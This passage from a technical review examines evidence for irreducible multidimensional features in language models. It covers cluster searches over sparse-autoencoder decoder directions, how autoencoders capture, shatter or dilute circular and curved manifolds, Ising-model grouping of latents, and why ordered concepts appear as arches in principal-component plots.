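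These clusters may be real features that nobody has interpreted. A circle of weekdays is easy to recognise because everyone knows the order of the days. A two-dimensional feature of syntax or context might have no familiar order, and colouring its points by token might not reveal its meaning. The next-token patterns in "such" and "B" are weak evidence for this view.

These high-ranking clusters may also be false positives, because the test could mistake a mixture for an irreducible feature. A cluster might contain ten unrelated tokens, each with its own direction plus a component that they all share. In the full space they form a one-hot code, which the definition excludes as a mixture. But Engels and colleagues computed the indices only in planes, where the tokens would appear as ten scattered clumps. Few lines would pass through more than two clumps, so the mixture index would be about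 20% to 30%, close to that of a perfect circle. Knowing one coordinate would nearly identify the token, so the separability index could exceed two bits. If the clumps were tight, the cluster would score well above 1, compared with 0.50 for the clearest weekday plane. The ranking may therefore favour clusters with many distinct tokens, which would fit the clear token patterns in the top clusters.

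A small number of points can also inflate the score. Engels and colleagues estimated mutual information by sorting points into a 40-by-40 grid. With few points, chance gaps can look like a relationship between the coordinates. On this grid, 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from a square would give about 0.4 bits instead of zero, and 500 points would give about 0.8. The weekday plane, which does have structure, scored 0.95.

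Irreducible features make up 2.8% of GPT-2's clusters if all 28 top clusters qualify, and 0.3% if only the three circles do. It would help decide between these estimates to change the activations within each plane and check whether the model's output changes predictably. Engels and colleagues ran such experiments on the day and month circles but not on the uninterpreted clusters.

### A search for belief states

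In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched directly for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a newer Google model, using an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20. Levinson applied k-subspace clustering to the decoder directions, which groups those that lie near a shared low-dimensional subspace. Unlike the Mistral method, it can group two latents at right angles even if no chain of similar latents connects them.

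Levinson ran the clustering twice, once with 512 clusters and once with 768, and kept the clusters with an estimated three or more dimensions. Levinson then used a small neural network to try to fit each cluster's points inside a simplex (a triangle if it has three corners, a tetrahedron if it has four). Thirteen clusters passed this screen, eleven with triangles and two with tetrahedra. Each contained 4 to 26 latents.

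For comparison, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes and applied the same screen. Three random groups passed, compared with 13 real clusters. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, a split at least this favourable to the real clusters would occur only about 1% of the time. But random grouping separates latents with related meanings, so this comparison doesn't test whether groups of related one-dimensional features would pass as often as the real clusters did.

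The main follow-up test was whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent does. Five of the 13 clusters passed, either on points near the corners or on points in the interior. According to the text and the results table, none of the three random groups passed, though the table's caption mentions one that did.

Five real clusters passed the test and no random groups did, which Levinson treats as the central finding. This is weaker evidence than it appears because there were only three random groups. If all 16 groups had been equally likely to pass, the five that passed would all have been real clusters about 29% of the time. The test also compares position in the simplex, which takes at least two numbers to describe, with the activity of one latent, which is a single number. Two independent one-dimensional features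 could therefore pass. The test can provide evidence against the idea that one latent carries all the information, but it doesn't test for irreducibility.

Levinson also tested whether pushing the model's activations towards a chosen corner changed the generated text to match. The highest score, 0.419, came from a cluster of six latents that had also passed the prediction test near the corners. The random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, which overlaps with the scores of most of the real clusters.

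The top cluster seems to represent grammatical person, with corners for third, first and second person. But the language model that judged the text scored only 0.069 at recognising the second-person corner, even in unaltered text. The clear steering effects were between first and third person. They are the best evidence for this triangle, but a one-dimensional feature could explain them.

Of the 1,280 clusters, 13 (1.0%) looked like simplices, five (0.4%) also passed the prediction test, and one (0.08%) also had the highest steering score. These yields aren't directly comparable with those for circles, because Levinson tested for a different shape and the 1,280 clusters aren't separate candidates. They come from two runs that divided the same latents in different ways. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

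### Other work on decoder clusters

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, clustered the latents of the same GPT-2 and Mistral 7B SAEs as the original search. They used spectral clustering for GPT-2. For Mistral, they linked every pair of latents with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. This is equivalent to single-linkage hierarchical clustering cut at that threshold. Engels and colleagues had proposed single linkage as a possible improvement to their own method.

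Dalili and Mahdavi counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance among the decoder directions in each cluster of more than three latents. The median ratio of latents to dimensions was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. They infer that many latents share low-dimensional structure.

The Mistral figure is only a little above what unrelated latents would give. If a cluster's directions share one component and are otherwise perpendicular, subtracting their average leaves one fewer dimension than there are latents, and about four fifths of those dimensions account for 80% of the variance. The ratio is then between 1.25 and 1.5 for most cluster sizes. The GPT-2 figure is clearer evidence of shared structure. Neither figure shows that a cluster represents one irreducible feature, and Dalili and Mahdavi didn't use them to count new cases.

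Decoder similarity performed poorly in a direct test on known shapes. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) from SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity did not separate the nine latents by concept, while measures based on which latents are active together did better. An unsupervised search using one such measure found temperature, colours and political bias again, along with one new curved structure for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They identified these by the coherence of the groups and their plots and did not report how many candidates there were, so the search's yield can't be calculated. The test used only nine latents, but its result suggests that the original search could have missed features whose latents don't point in similar directions.

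Larger SAEs provide some indirect evidence. If many latents each covered a small region of one curved feature, they should have neighbours with very similar decoder directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such neighbours in language-model SAEs and found that latents were closer together than random directions would be, but only a modest share had a nearly identical neighbour. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, those neighbours were all dead, meaning they did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. In the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful share of latents had close neighbours.

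This makes it less likely that language-model SAEs use a large share of their latents to cover a few curved features very finely, but it doesn't rule out coarser coverage. For example, adjacent latents among the seven evenly spaced weekday latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.62, so they wouldn't count as nearly identical.

The original procedure had no obvious successor by December 2026. None of these later studies both applied the two indices to a newer model and reported the numbers of clusters inspected and irreducible features confirmed. The later counts therefore can't show whether the low yields were specific to GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

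It's also unclear what a cluster of similar decoder directions usually represents. Li, Michaud, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that latents that occur together in text also tend to lie near each other in space. Mathematics and code latents, for example, form a large region of their own, so some clusters may reflect subject matter. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats high decoder similarity as a sign that latents duplicate each other's meaning. If so, a tight cluster could be several copies of a one-dimensional feature. Clusters may not appear at all in some settings. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports no meaningful clustering in the decoder of an SAE for text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole passages).

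The month circle in GPT-2 is not a product of the clustering algorithm. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* recovered it without clustering, by selecting the 25 latents most relevant to month names and rebuilding the activations from those alone. But *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* obtained geometric structure for dates from twelve month-related latents using only which latents were active and how strongly, without their decoder directions. Correlated one-dimensional features could produce such a pattern, so a circle in a cluster's reconstruction isn't enough to show that the model has a two-dimensional feature.

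## How sparse autoencoders break up a multidimensional feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct a circle almost perfectly without having a small, fixed group of latents that represents it. It may instead have a separate latent for each arc. If the circle represents the days of the week, someone reading the latents one at a time will see "Monday" and "Tuesday" but no sign that all seven days share a plane. Whether a cluster search can recover the circle depends on how the SAE divided it.

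### One penalty for two tasks

Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ, with mᵢ ∈ ℳᵢ and i ∈ S

Each ℳᵢ is a feature manifold, mᵢ is a point on that manifold, and S is the small set of manifolds active on the token. This formulation resembles the multidimensional superposition hypothesis but does not require the features to be irreducible or statistically independent.

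Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity* that recovering the parts means finding which manifolds are active and where on each of them the activation lies. Sparsity suits the first task because few manifolds are active at once, but it doesn't suit the second, because a position in a plane takes two numbers wherever the point is. An ordinary SAE penalizes a second active latent equally whether it supplies another coordinate of the same concept or represents another concept.

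Latents also can't be negative, so two latents at right angles can reach only a quarter of the plane they span, a region that Fel and colleagues call a cone. To cover a circle around the origin, an SAE needs at least three directions or a fixed offset that moves the cone until it contains the whole circle. The two-latent SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on an artificial circle used an offset, which works when the circle is always active. But in a language model, the offset would apply to every token, most of which have nothing to do with weekdays.

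For the same reason, even a one-dimensional feature can take up two latents. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out the best code for a single number when the sparsity penalty is small. If the number is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the best code uses one latent. Otherwise it uses two that point in opposite directions. So a feature that occupies several latents isn't necessarily multidimensional.

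### One circle and ten latents

Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 1, the penalty λ is 0.1 for each active latent, and ten latents are spaced 36 degrees apart around the rim. Every point is then within 18 degrees of a latent. If the SAE uses only the nearest latent, the squared error is at most 0.095 and averages 0.032, so the average loss is 0.132. Using the two nearest latents reconstructs every point exactly but raises the loss to 0.2. Two latents with an offset also give a loss of 0.2. The loss is therefore lowest when the SAE uses one latent for each tenth of the circle, because activating a second latent always adds more penalty than it removes error.

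Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents, about as many as the shape's subspace has dimensions, rebuilds every point. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region of the shape, and almost none are active together. In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point, the set changes gradually along the shape, and no small fixed group can rebuild every point. They use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) has since used the same terms.

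The table shows one example of each outcome for the circle. In the dilution column, each latent is assumed to be active within 54 degrees of its own direction.

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents used for the circle | 2, with an offset | 10 | 10 |
| Latents active at a typical point | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs of latents that are ever active together | 1 of 1 | 0 of 45 | 20 of 45 |
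| Cosine between nearest decoder directions | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A TopK SAE has no penalty on active latents. Such a penalty would discourage dilution, since three active latents would add 0.3 to the loss. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on every token, so if k is larger than the token needs, the spare latents can be active without adding to the loss. In Bhalla and colleagues' artificial data, changing k moved SAEs from one outcome to another.

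Many SAEs penalise total activation instead of the number of active latents, which also favours tiling. An exact code that uses the two latents on either side of each point needs an average total activation of 1.27 if the circle has four latents, 1.03 if it has ten and 1.01 if it has 24. Dorrell argues more generally that whenever two latents are active on a point, a new latent pointing directly at it could reconstruct it with less activation. A wide enough dictionary therefore has an optimal solution with one latent per data point, except that points on the same ray from the offset can share one.

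This splitting can continue indefinitely for a continuous circle, but for an idealised week of seven points it ends at seven latents, one for each day. Those latents would activate in exactly the same pattern as seven unrelated day labels. Only their decoder directions, which would all lie in one plane, would show the circle.

Dorrell's argument assumes that the code for each point can be chosen freely, but a real encoder is more limited. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* showed SAEs tiling a circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents when every point had the same strength. When strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis.

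The encoder's threshold may explain the difference. A latent becomes active when its dot product with the activation is large enough. A threshold of 0.951 confines a latent to its own 36-degree tile at strength 1, but lets it become active across 123 degrees at strength 2. A TopK SAE can avoid this problem because it keeps only the latents with the largest values, and doubling an activation roughly doubles all of those values. Bhalla and colleagues' plots of the weekday shape fit this account, since the TopK SAE divided the surrounding space by angle, while the SAE with a penalty on total activation divided it along straight boundaries. GPT-2's weekday cluster varies in strength, which makes very fine tiling less likely there.

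Fel and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to the unit whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the shape's variance that unit reconstructed. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, against 0.99 for an ideal decomposition. The score for the curved shapes alone may be lower, because a single latent can represent a line. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) likewise concludes that ordinary SAEs break manifolds into fragments.

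### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove a subspace recovery theorem that gives sufficient conditions for capture. Suppose that:

- the shape lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, which may be offset from the origin;
- the dictionary contains k latents whose decoder directions span exactly that subspace;
- the cosine between any two decoder directions in the whole dictionary, ignoring its sign, is below 1/(2k − 1);
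- the SAE rebuilds every point of the shape with an error of at most η.

Those k latents alone then reconstruct every point with an error of at most a constant times η, where the constant depends only on k and the largest cosine.

The third condition is strict. For a circle, k is 2, so the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/3, which means they must be at least about 70 degrees apart. The ten latents on the circle fail this condition because neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.81, well above the limit. For a shape that needs five dimensions, the limit is 1/9.

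The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a step-by-step search for the best latents that can use them in negative amounts. This matters for circles around the origin because, without an offset, nonnegative latents need at least three directions to cover the plane. Among any three lines through the origin in a plane, two are within 60 degrees of each other, so the cosine between their directions is at least 0.5 in absolute value. An ordinary SAE that covers such a circle without an offset therefore can't satisfy the theorem.

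Finally, the theorem assumes the dictionary already contains suitable latents. It doesn't show that training would produce them, and in the example above the training objective favoured a different arrangement.

### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model whose activations have 4,096 entries. They used 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of entries in an activation.

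The SAEs came in five designs, which differ in how they keep the code sparse. The standard SAE penalises total activation, and TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested sets of latents, so that the smaller sets must also give a usable reconstruction. The last four designs had target sparsities of 64, 128 and 256 active latents per token. The analysis covered the 16 of the 25 listed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

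For each concept whose shape they had already mapped with chosen prompts, Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one at a time, always adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. They then measured how well the selected latents alone rebuilt the shape. Averaged over concepts and SAE designs, variance explained levelled off only at a number of latents well above the dimension of each shape's subspace. If an SAE had captured a circle, variance explained would have levelled off after about two latents. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

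The comparison puts SAEs at somewhat of a disadvantage, because their latents are nonnegative and they may need two per dimension even in the best case. An average can also hide individual concepts that one design did capture. In a real model, unlike in artificial data, nobody knows exactly what the concept contributes to the activation. The test for sentence length used 5,000 Wikipedia passages, which also differ in subject and grammar. If that variation remained in the target, reconstructing the target would take extra latents even if the SAE had captured sentence length perfectly.

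The activity of individual latents gives more direct evidence of tiling. On the weekday shape, different latents responded most strongly to different days. On the temperature shape, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end, and a latent for extreme heat was active at the other. The temperature example comes from *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the researchers' plain-language account of the work, published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Adding more latents to a reconstruction approximated each shape with a series of flat pieces.

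The researchers classify temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines and describe political bias as one-dimensional, so they treat five of the nine concepts on their list as one-dimensional. SAEs evidently split ordered quantities into regions whether or not those quantities need a second dimension. Finding many latents for one concept is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is irreducible.

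The result for years can also be interpreted another way. In most SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat both kinds as parts of a single helix. But in a set of consecutive years, the last digit gives almost no information about the decade. If the model stores the two in different directions, they could be separable features that always occur together.

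The shapes seem to come from the model rather than from any particular SAE. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, the decoder directions matched only weakly, but the activity of the latents matched strongly on points from a single manifold. Different SAEs seem to divide the same shape in different places, so searching one SAE's decoder directions may reveal a feature that the same search would miss in another.

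### What cluster searches miss

The cosine-based searches of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B can miss a shape that the autoencoder has captured, because the shape's latents may be at right angles to each other. The arrangement with two latents per dimension is no easier to find, since a circle's four latents have cosines of 0 and −1. In a dictionary that satisfies the recovery theorem for a circle, no cosine exceeds 1/3. The Mistral search deleted every link below 0.5, so it would have found no clusters in such a dictionary.

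Tiling is easier for a method that links neighbours, because each of the ten latents around the circle has a cosine of 0.81 with the next. But the latents aren't similar as a group, since those three or more steps apart have negative cosines and the average over all 45 pairs is −0.11. In general, n vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(n − 1), which is below the roughly zero average of unrelated directions.

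A search that ranked clusters by average cosine would therefore put a perfectly balanced ring near the bottom. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 had a strong shared component, visible as the intensity direction. This component raises every cosine in the group, which makes such circles easier to find by similarity.

Tiling can also distort the plot after a search has found the right group. If only the nearest of ten latents is active, the SAE reconstructs each point as a multiple of that latent's direction, and a continuous circle becomes ten short dashes. The circle's mixture index at ε = 0.1 rises from 22% to about 29%, so the feature looks more reducible than it is. Any meaningful positions between the latents also disappear. Bhalla and colleagues got a more faithful picture by projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions.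 The plots in the earlier search showed reconstructions from the latents' activity, so they may have understated how continuous the circles were.

### Five ways to compare latents

In their test of nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures:

- the cosine similarity of decoder directions;
- the probability that one latent is active given that the other is;
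- the Pearson correlation of their activation strengths;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often chance would produce the overlap;
- the coupling between them in an Ising model, a statistical model of on/off units borrowed from the physics of magnets.

A good measure should give high values to the nine pairs that share a concept and low values to the 27 pairs that cross concepts. The Ising couplings and the conditional probabilities separated the two kinds of pairs most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation did not reveal the three groups.

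Nine latents from one model are enough to show that cosine similarity can fail, but not how often it does. The concepts were also easy to separate using measures based on joint activity. Texts about colours, weekdays and temperatures differ in subject, so latents for different concepts would rarely be active together, even if each concept were only a loose collection of related words. Days and months would have been a harder test because they often occur in the same sentences.

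### Grouping latents with an Ising model

The Ising method discards the strength of each latent and records only whether it is active (s = +1) or inactive (s = −1). It then fits the probability of each complete pattern of activity:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j are related after controlling for all the others. A positive coupling means that they tend to be active together, a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, and zero means that they are independent given the rest. Controlling for the other latents helps to remove indirect links, such as when two latents occur together only because both accompany a third.

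With two latents, the coupling is ¼ ln(p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁)), where p₁₁ is the share of tokens on which both are active, p₀₀ is the share on which neither is, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the shares on which only one is. The table compares this coupling with ordinary correlation for two latents that are each active on 1% of tokens.

| How often they are active together | Correlation (on/off) | Ising coupling |
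|---|---|---|
| On half of each latent's tokens | 0.49 | 1.32 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth as often as chance predicts | −0.009 | −0.58 |

The last pair exclude each other, which is clear from the coupling but barely visible in the correlation. This probably helps explain why Pearson correlation did poorly on tiled shapes.

The three outcomes should leave different patterns of couplings. Couplings are mostly positive under capture and mostly negative under shattering. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group of latents by its signed cohesion, the average sign of its couplings. If the signs followed the overlaps in the ten-latent example, shattering would score −1 and dilution −0.11, with 20 positive and 25 negative couplings. Capture by two latents would score +1. Latents of one manifold may either attract or exclude each other, so the method ignores the signs and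 looks for communities of latents with couplings of large magnitude.

However, exclusion doesn't show that two latents belong to the same feature. A latent active only on the word "Monday" excludes one active only on "Tuesday", but it also excludes one active only on "carrot". Under the statistical definition of irreducibility, parts that never occur together indicate a mixture, which counts as reducible. Strong negative couplings can therefore be used to regroup latents that split up a circular feature, but they can't establish that a group of latents came from such a feature.

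A final check is meant to remove false groups. The artificial-data version of the method keeps a group if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its latents' activity. This should work for capture, but it could reject a perfectly shattered circle. If the circle is split among ten equally common latents that are active one at a time, the variation is spread evenly over nine components. The circle's two dimensions would appear only after multiplying the activity by the decoder directions.

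Exclusion is even harder to detect between rare features. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 1% of tokens coincide about 100 times in a million tokens, so only ten coincidences would be clear evidence of exclusion. If each is active on only 0.01% of tokens, they would coincide by chance about once in every 100 million tokens, so seeing no coincidences in a million would not be evidence of exclusion. Many of a model's features may be at least that rare.

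Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the method works least well under dilution, where mixed couplings don't form clear communities, and they found real SAEs in this condition. They call grouping latents after training a workaround, and Goodfire says it is probably not the most efficient approach.

They nevertheless applied it to a BatchTopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 latents and k set to 64. The search found temperature, colours and political bias, three concepts they had already mapped, and a new structure for scientific uncertainty that follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision.

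These findings show that joint activity can reveal coherent groups without a predefined list of concepts, but they add little to the count of irreducible features. The researchers classify temperature and political bias as one-dimensional, and a degree of uncertainty might be one-dimensional too. Of the four features, only colour is clearly multidimensional by their account, which describes it as a paraboloid (a bowl-shaped surface). They didn't apply the separability or mixture index to any of the four.

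The search's success rate is unknown, because neither the paper nor Goodfire's account, which shows "a few manifolds" from the search, gives the number of candidates. The paper also doesn't report whether the search recovered the other six concepts, which include the days of the week.

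## Curved representations of concepts chosen in advance

A researcher who already suspects that a model represents some concept as a curve can test for that curve directly, without searching through thousands of clusters. The researcher usually takes a template sentence, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", fills in many temperatures, records the model's activation at the last token of each sentence, and finds the principal components of those activations. Little else varies between the sentences, so the leading components should mostly reflect temperature. If the temperatures lie in order along a curve when plotted on those components, the model represents temperature at least partly by position on that curve.

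This approach avoids the damage an SAE does to a shape, and knowing the order of the values makes a curve easy to recognise. But the approach may make curves too easy to find, because almost any ordered concept will produce one.

### What the template studies found

Bhalla and colleagues tested their SAEs on nine concepts, most of which they mapped using sentences built from templates. They used 99 sentences about ages, 150 about temperatures, 420 giving a time and a day, and about 900 pairing a colour with its numerical code. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days formed a circle. The colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as the other dimension.

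They also changed activations to see whether the output would change too. For temperature, they averaged the activations within each of several ranges, then moved one sentence's activation from one average to the next while tracking the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly, so position on the shape affects what the model writes, though moving the activation along a single direction from cold to hot could have the same effect.

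A plot invites the viewer to see a familiar shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, replaced this judgement with a score. Their method starts from a proposed shape, such as a circle for dates, and works out the distance d that each pair of dates would have on it. It then learns a linear projection W of the activations into three dimensions that reproduces those distances as closely as possible. On prompts held out from the fitting, the remaining error is the stress:

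S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

One study tested how well seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and unordered clusters, fitted the representations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on questions about time. Dates fitted a circle best. Durations and frequencies fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, although the values in the prompts were also spaced that way. In a separate test, city locations fitted a sphere better than the other surfaces tested.

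The scores were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to identify the best-scoring shape. They suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes for one concept. The shape also depended on the question. By the end of a prompt about three people's birthdays, the dates formed a circle if the question was about order and separate clusters if it was about who was born in spring. A count of curved concepts could therefore change with the wording of the templates.

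A fitted projection can also create a shape that isn't prominent in the model. If each date had its own unrelated direction, some linear projection would still arrange the dates in a circle. Held-out prompts guard against this only if they contain dates that weren't used to fit the projection. But Tiblias and colleagues showed that randomised labels fit badly, so the method doesn't fit every labelling well.

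In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied quantities that a model has to track while reading: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They followed up work on how a Claude model counts characters in a line of text. For each value, they averaged the activations, then counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages.

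Bracket depth and table columns needed one component in all three models tested. Table rows needed three or four in the Gemma models but collapsed to a line in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. Numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order in the plot, though a linear probe could partly recover their magnitude.

| Study | Concept | Model | Dimension or shape found | Irreducibility tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
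| Bhalla and colleagues | Age, temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Line | No |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Day of the week | Llama 3.1 8B | Circle | No |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Colour | Llama 3.1 8B | Bowl-shaped surface | No |
| Tiblias and colleagues | Date in the year | Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Circle | No |
| Tiblias and colleagues | Duration, frequency | Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Line, logarithmic spacing | No |
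| Tiblias and colleagues | City location | Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Sphere | No |
| Bassi and Tomar | Bracket depth, table column | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-4B | 1 component | No |
| Bassi and Tomar | Indentation | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-4B | 2–3 components | No |
| Bassi and Tomar | Table row | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 3–4 components | No |
| Bassi and Tomar | Table row | Qwen3-4B | 1 component | No |
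| Bassi and Tomar | Order of magnitude | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-4B | 4–5 components | No |

None of the three studies computed the separability or mixture index, and at least one of the multidimensional shapes they found is probably reducible. Tiblias and colleagues used some sentences that gave both a starting date and a duration. When they supplied both as labels, they recovered a flat sheet with duration along one axis and date along the other. If the prompts paired dates and durations roughly at random, this sheet is two separable one-dimensional features that occur together.

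The component counts are also less informative than they look. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 differed clearly. A single component can capture most of that variance by separating "not nested" from "nested", without measuring depth. The collapse in Qwen3-4B may not be specific to table rows. In Bassi and Tomar's layer-by-layer figures for that model, one component explains up to 98% of the variance for indentation and 95% for numbers. One direction with very large activations could dominate the variance in all of these cases.

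To check that the leading components mattered, they replaced three of them with the values from a token with a different label. For table rows, this lowered a probe's accuracy by 0.58 to 0.69, while replacing random directions lowered it by at most 0.01. The result shows where the information is, but they did not test whether the model's own output changed.

### Why an ordered concept usually bends

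Statisticians in other fields have long known that a single ordered quantity often appears as a curve in a plot of principal components. They call this the horseshoe, arch or Guttman effect. *Consequences of PCA graphs, SNP codings, and PCA variants* describes it in genetic data on oats, where a one-dimensional gradient from spring to winter varieties appears as an arch. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* distinguishes horseshoes from arches by whether the ends of the curve turn towards each other, as they do in a horseshoe.

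*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) explained the effect using votes in the US House of Representatives. In its model, each legislator has a position between 0 and 1 on a left–right scale. Each bill divides the scale at a random point, and legislators on opposite sides vote differently. Two legislators therefore disagree on a share of bills equal to the distance between their positions.

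Each voting record is a list of hundreds of votes. The squared distance between two records is proportional to the number of disagreements, so it grows in proportion to the gap between the legislators' positions. On a straight line, it would grow with the square of the gap, so the records can't lie on one. As a legislator's position moves from left to right, the record has to keep changing in new directions.

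For many legislators spread evenly over positions t, the principal components of these records are waves: the first follows cos πt, the second cos 2πt, the third cos 3πt, and so on. They explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Since

cos 2πt = 2 cos² πt − 1,

plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, even though one number per legislator generated all the data. Diaconis and colleagues found two such curves, one for each party, in the real votes of 401 members on 669 roll calls in 2005.

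Principal component analysis only rotates the data and drops some dimensions, so it can't bend a straight line, and the curve it shows is really in the data. The curve arises whenever similarity falls quickly at first and then levels off, as it does for ecological samples too far apart to share any species. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* attributes the horseshoe to this kind of saturation. Two visible dimensions therefore don't imply that the data contain two quantities.

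The same arithmetic gives a baseline for Bassi and Tomar's component counts. If squared distance grows in proportion to the gap between values, 15 evenly spaced values need five components to explain 90% of the variance, and nine values need four. In the Gemma models, 15 table rows needed three or four components, so one ordered quantity could easily account for them. The nine orders of magnitude needed four or five, which also fits, but the arch effect doesn't explain why the magnitudes appeared out of order.

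An arch also meets the definition of irreducibility. A straight line crosses a parabola at no more than two points, so the arch isn't a mixture, and its two coordinates are strongly dependent under every rotation, so it isn't separable. Its mixture index at ε = 0.1 is about 48%, compared with 22% for a perfect circle and 47.5% for GPT-2's weekday cluster. A curved timeline therefore counts as an irreducible two-dimensional feature under the statistical definition, although it represents one number. Including such curves gives a much higher prevalence than counting only cycles and surfaces.

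This affects one of the five circles from the cluster searches. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replotted GPT-2's representations of twentieth-century years in three dimensions and found a single winding curve with two ends. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. The years appear to form a bent timeline, and they have no natural reason to form a loop because they don't repeat in a cycle as days and months do.

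### Where the curves come from

Modell and colleagues suggest that curved representations are useful to the model. If it stored temperature on a straight line, any linear reading would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat, so none could peak at mild weather. On an arch, the second component separates the middle from both ends, so a later layer can pick out "mild" in one linear step. More generally, they show that a curve winding through p + 2 dimensions allows linear readings of every polynomial up to degree p.

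They also explain how distance along such a curve can reflect distance between the concept's values. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby values is a smooth function g of their squared distance d², with g(0) = 1. For unit vectors, the squared distance in activation space is 2 − 2g(d²), which is approximately −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept, and the same ratio holds for longer paths, however much the curve bends.

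Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shapes to the text itself. They start with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Such embeddings approximately encode the leading patterns in

log( Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) ),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual frequencies. For months, this quantity depends mostly on how far apart the two months are in the year. If it depends on nothing else, the principal components must be sine and cosine waves, and the slowest pair of waves forms a circle. For years of history, which don't wrap around, the same argument gives an open curve with ripples.

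Both shapes appeared in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of language models. Word embeddings have no layers that could do arithmetic with a circle, so finding a circle in a language model is weak evidence that the model uses it.

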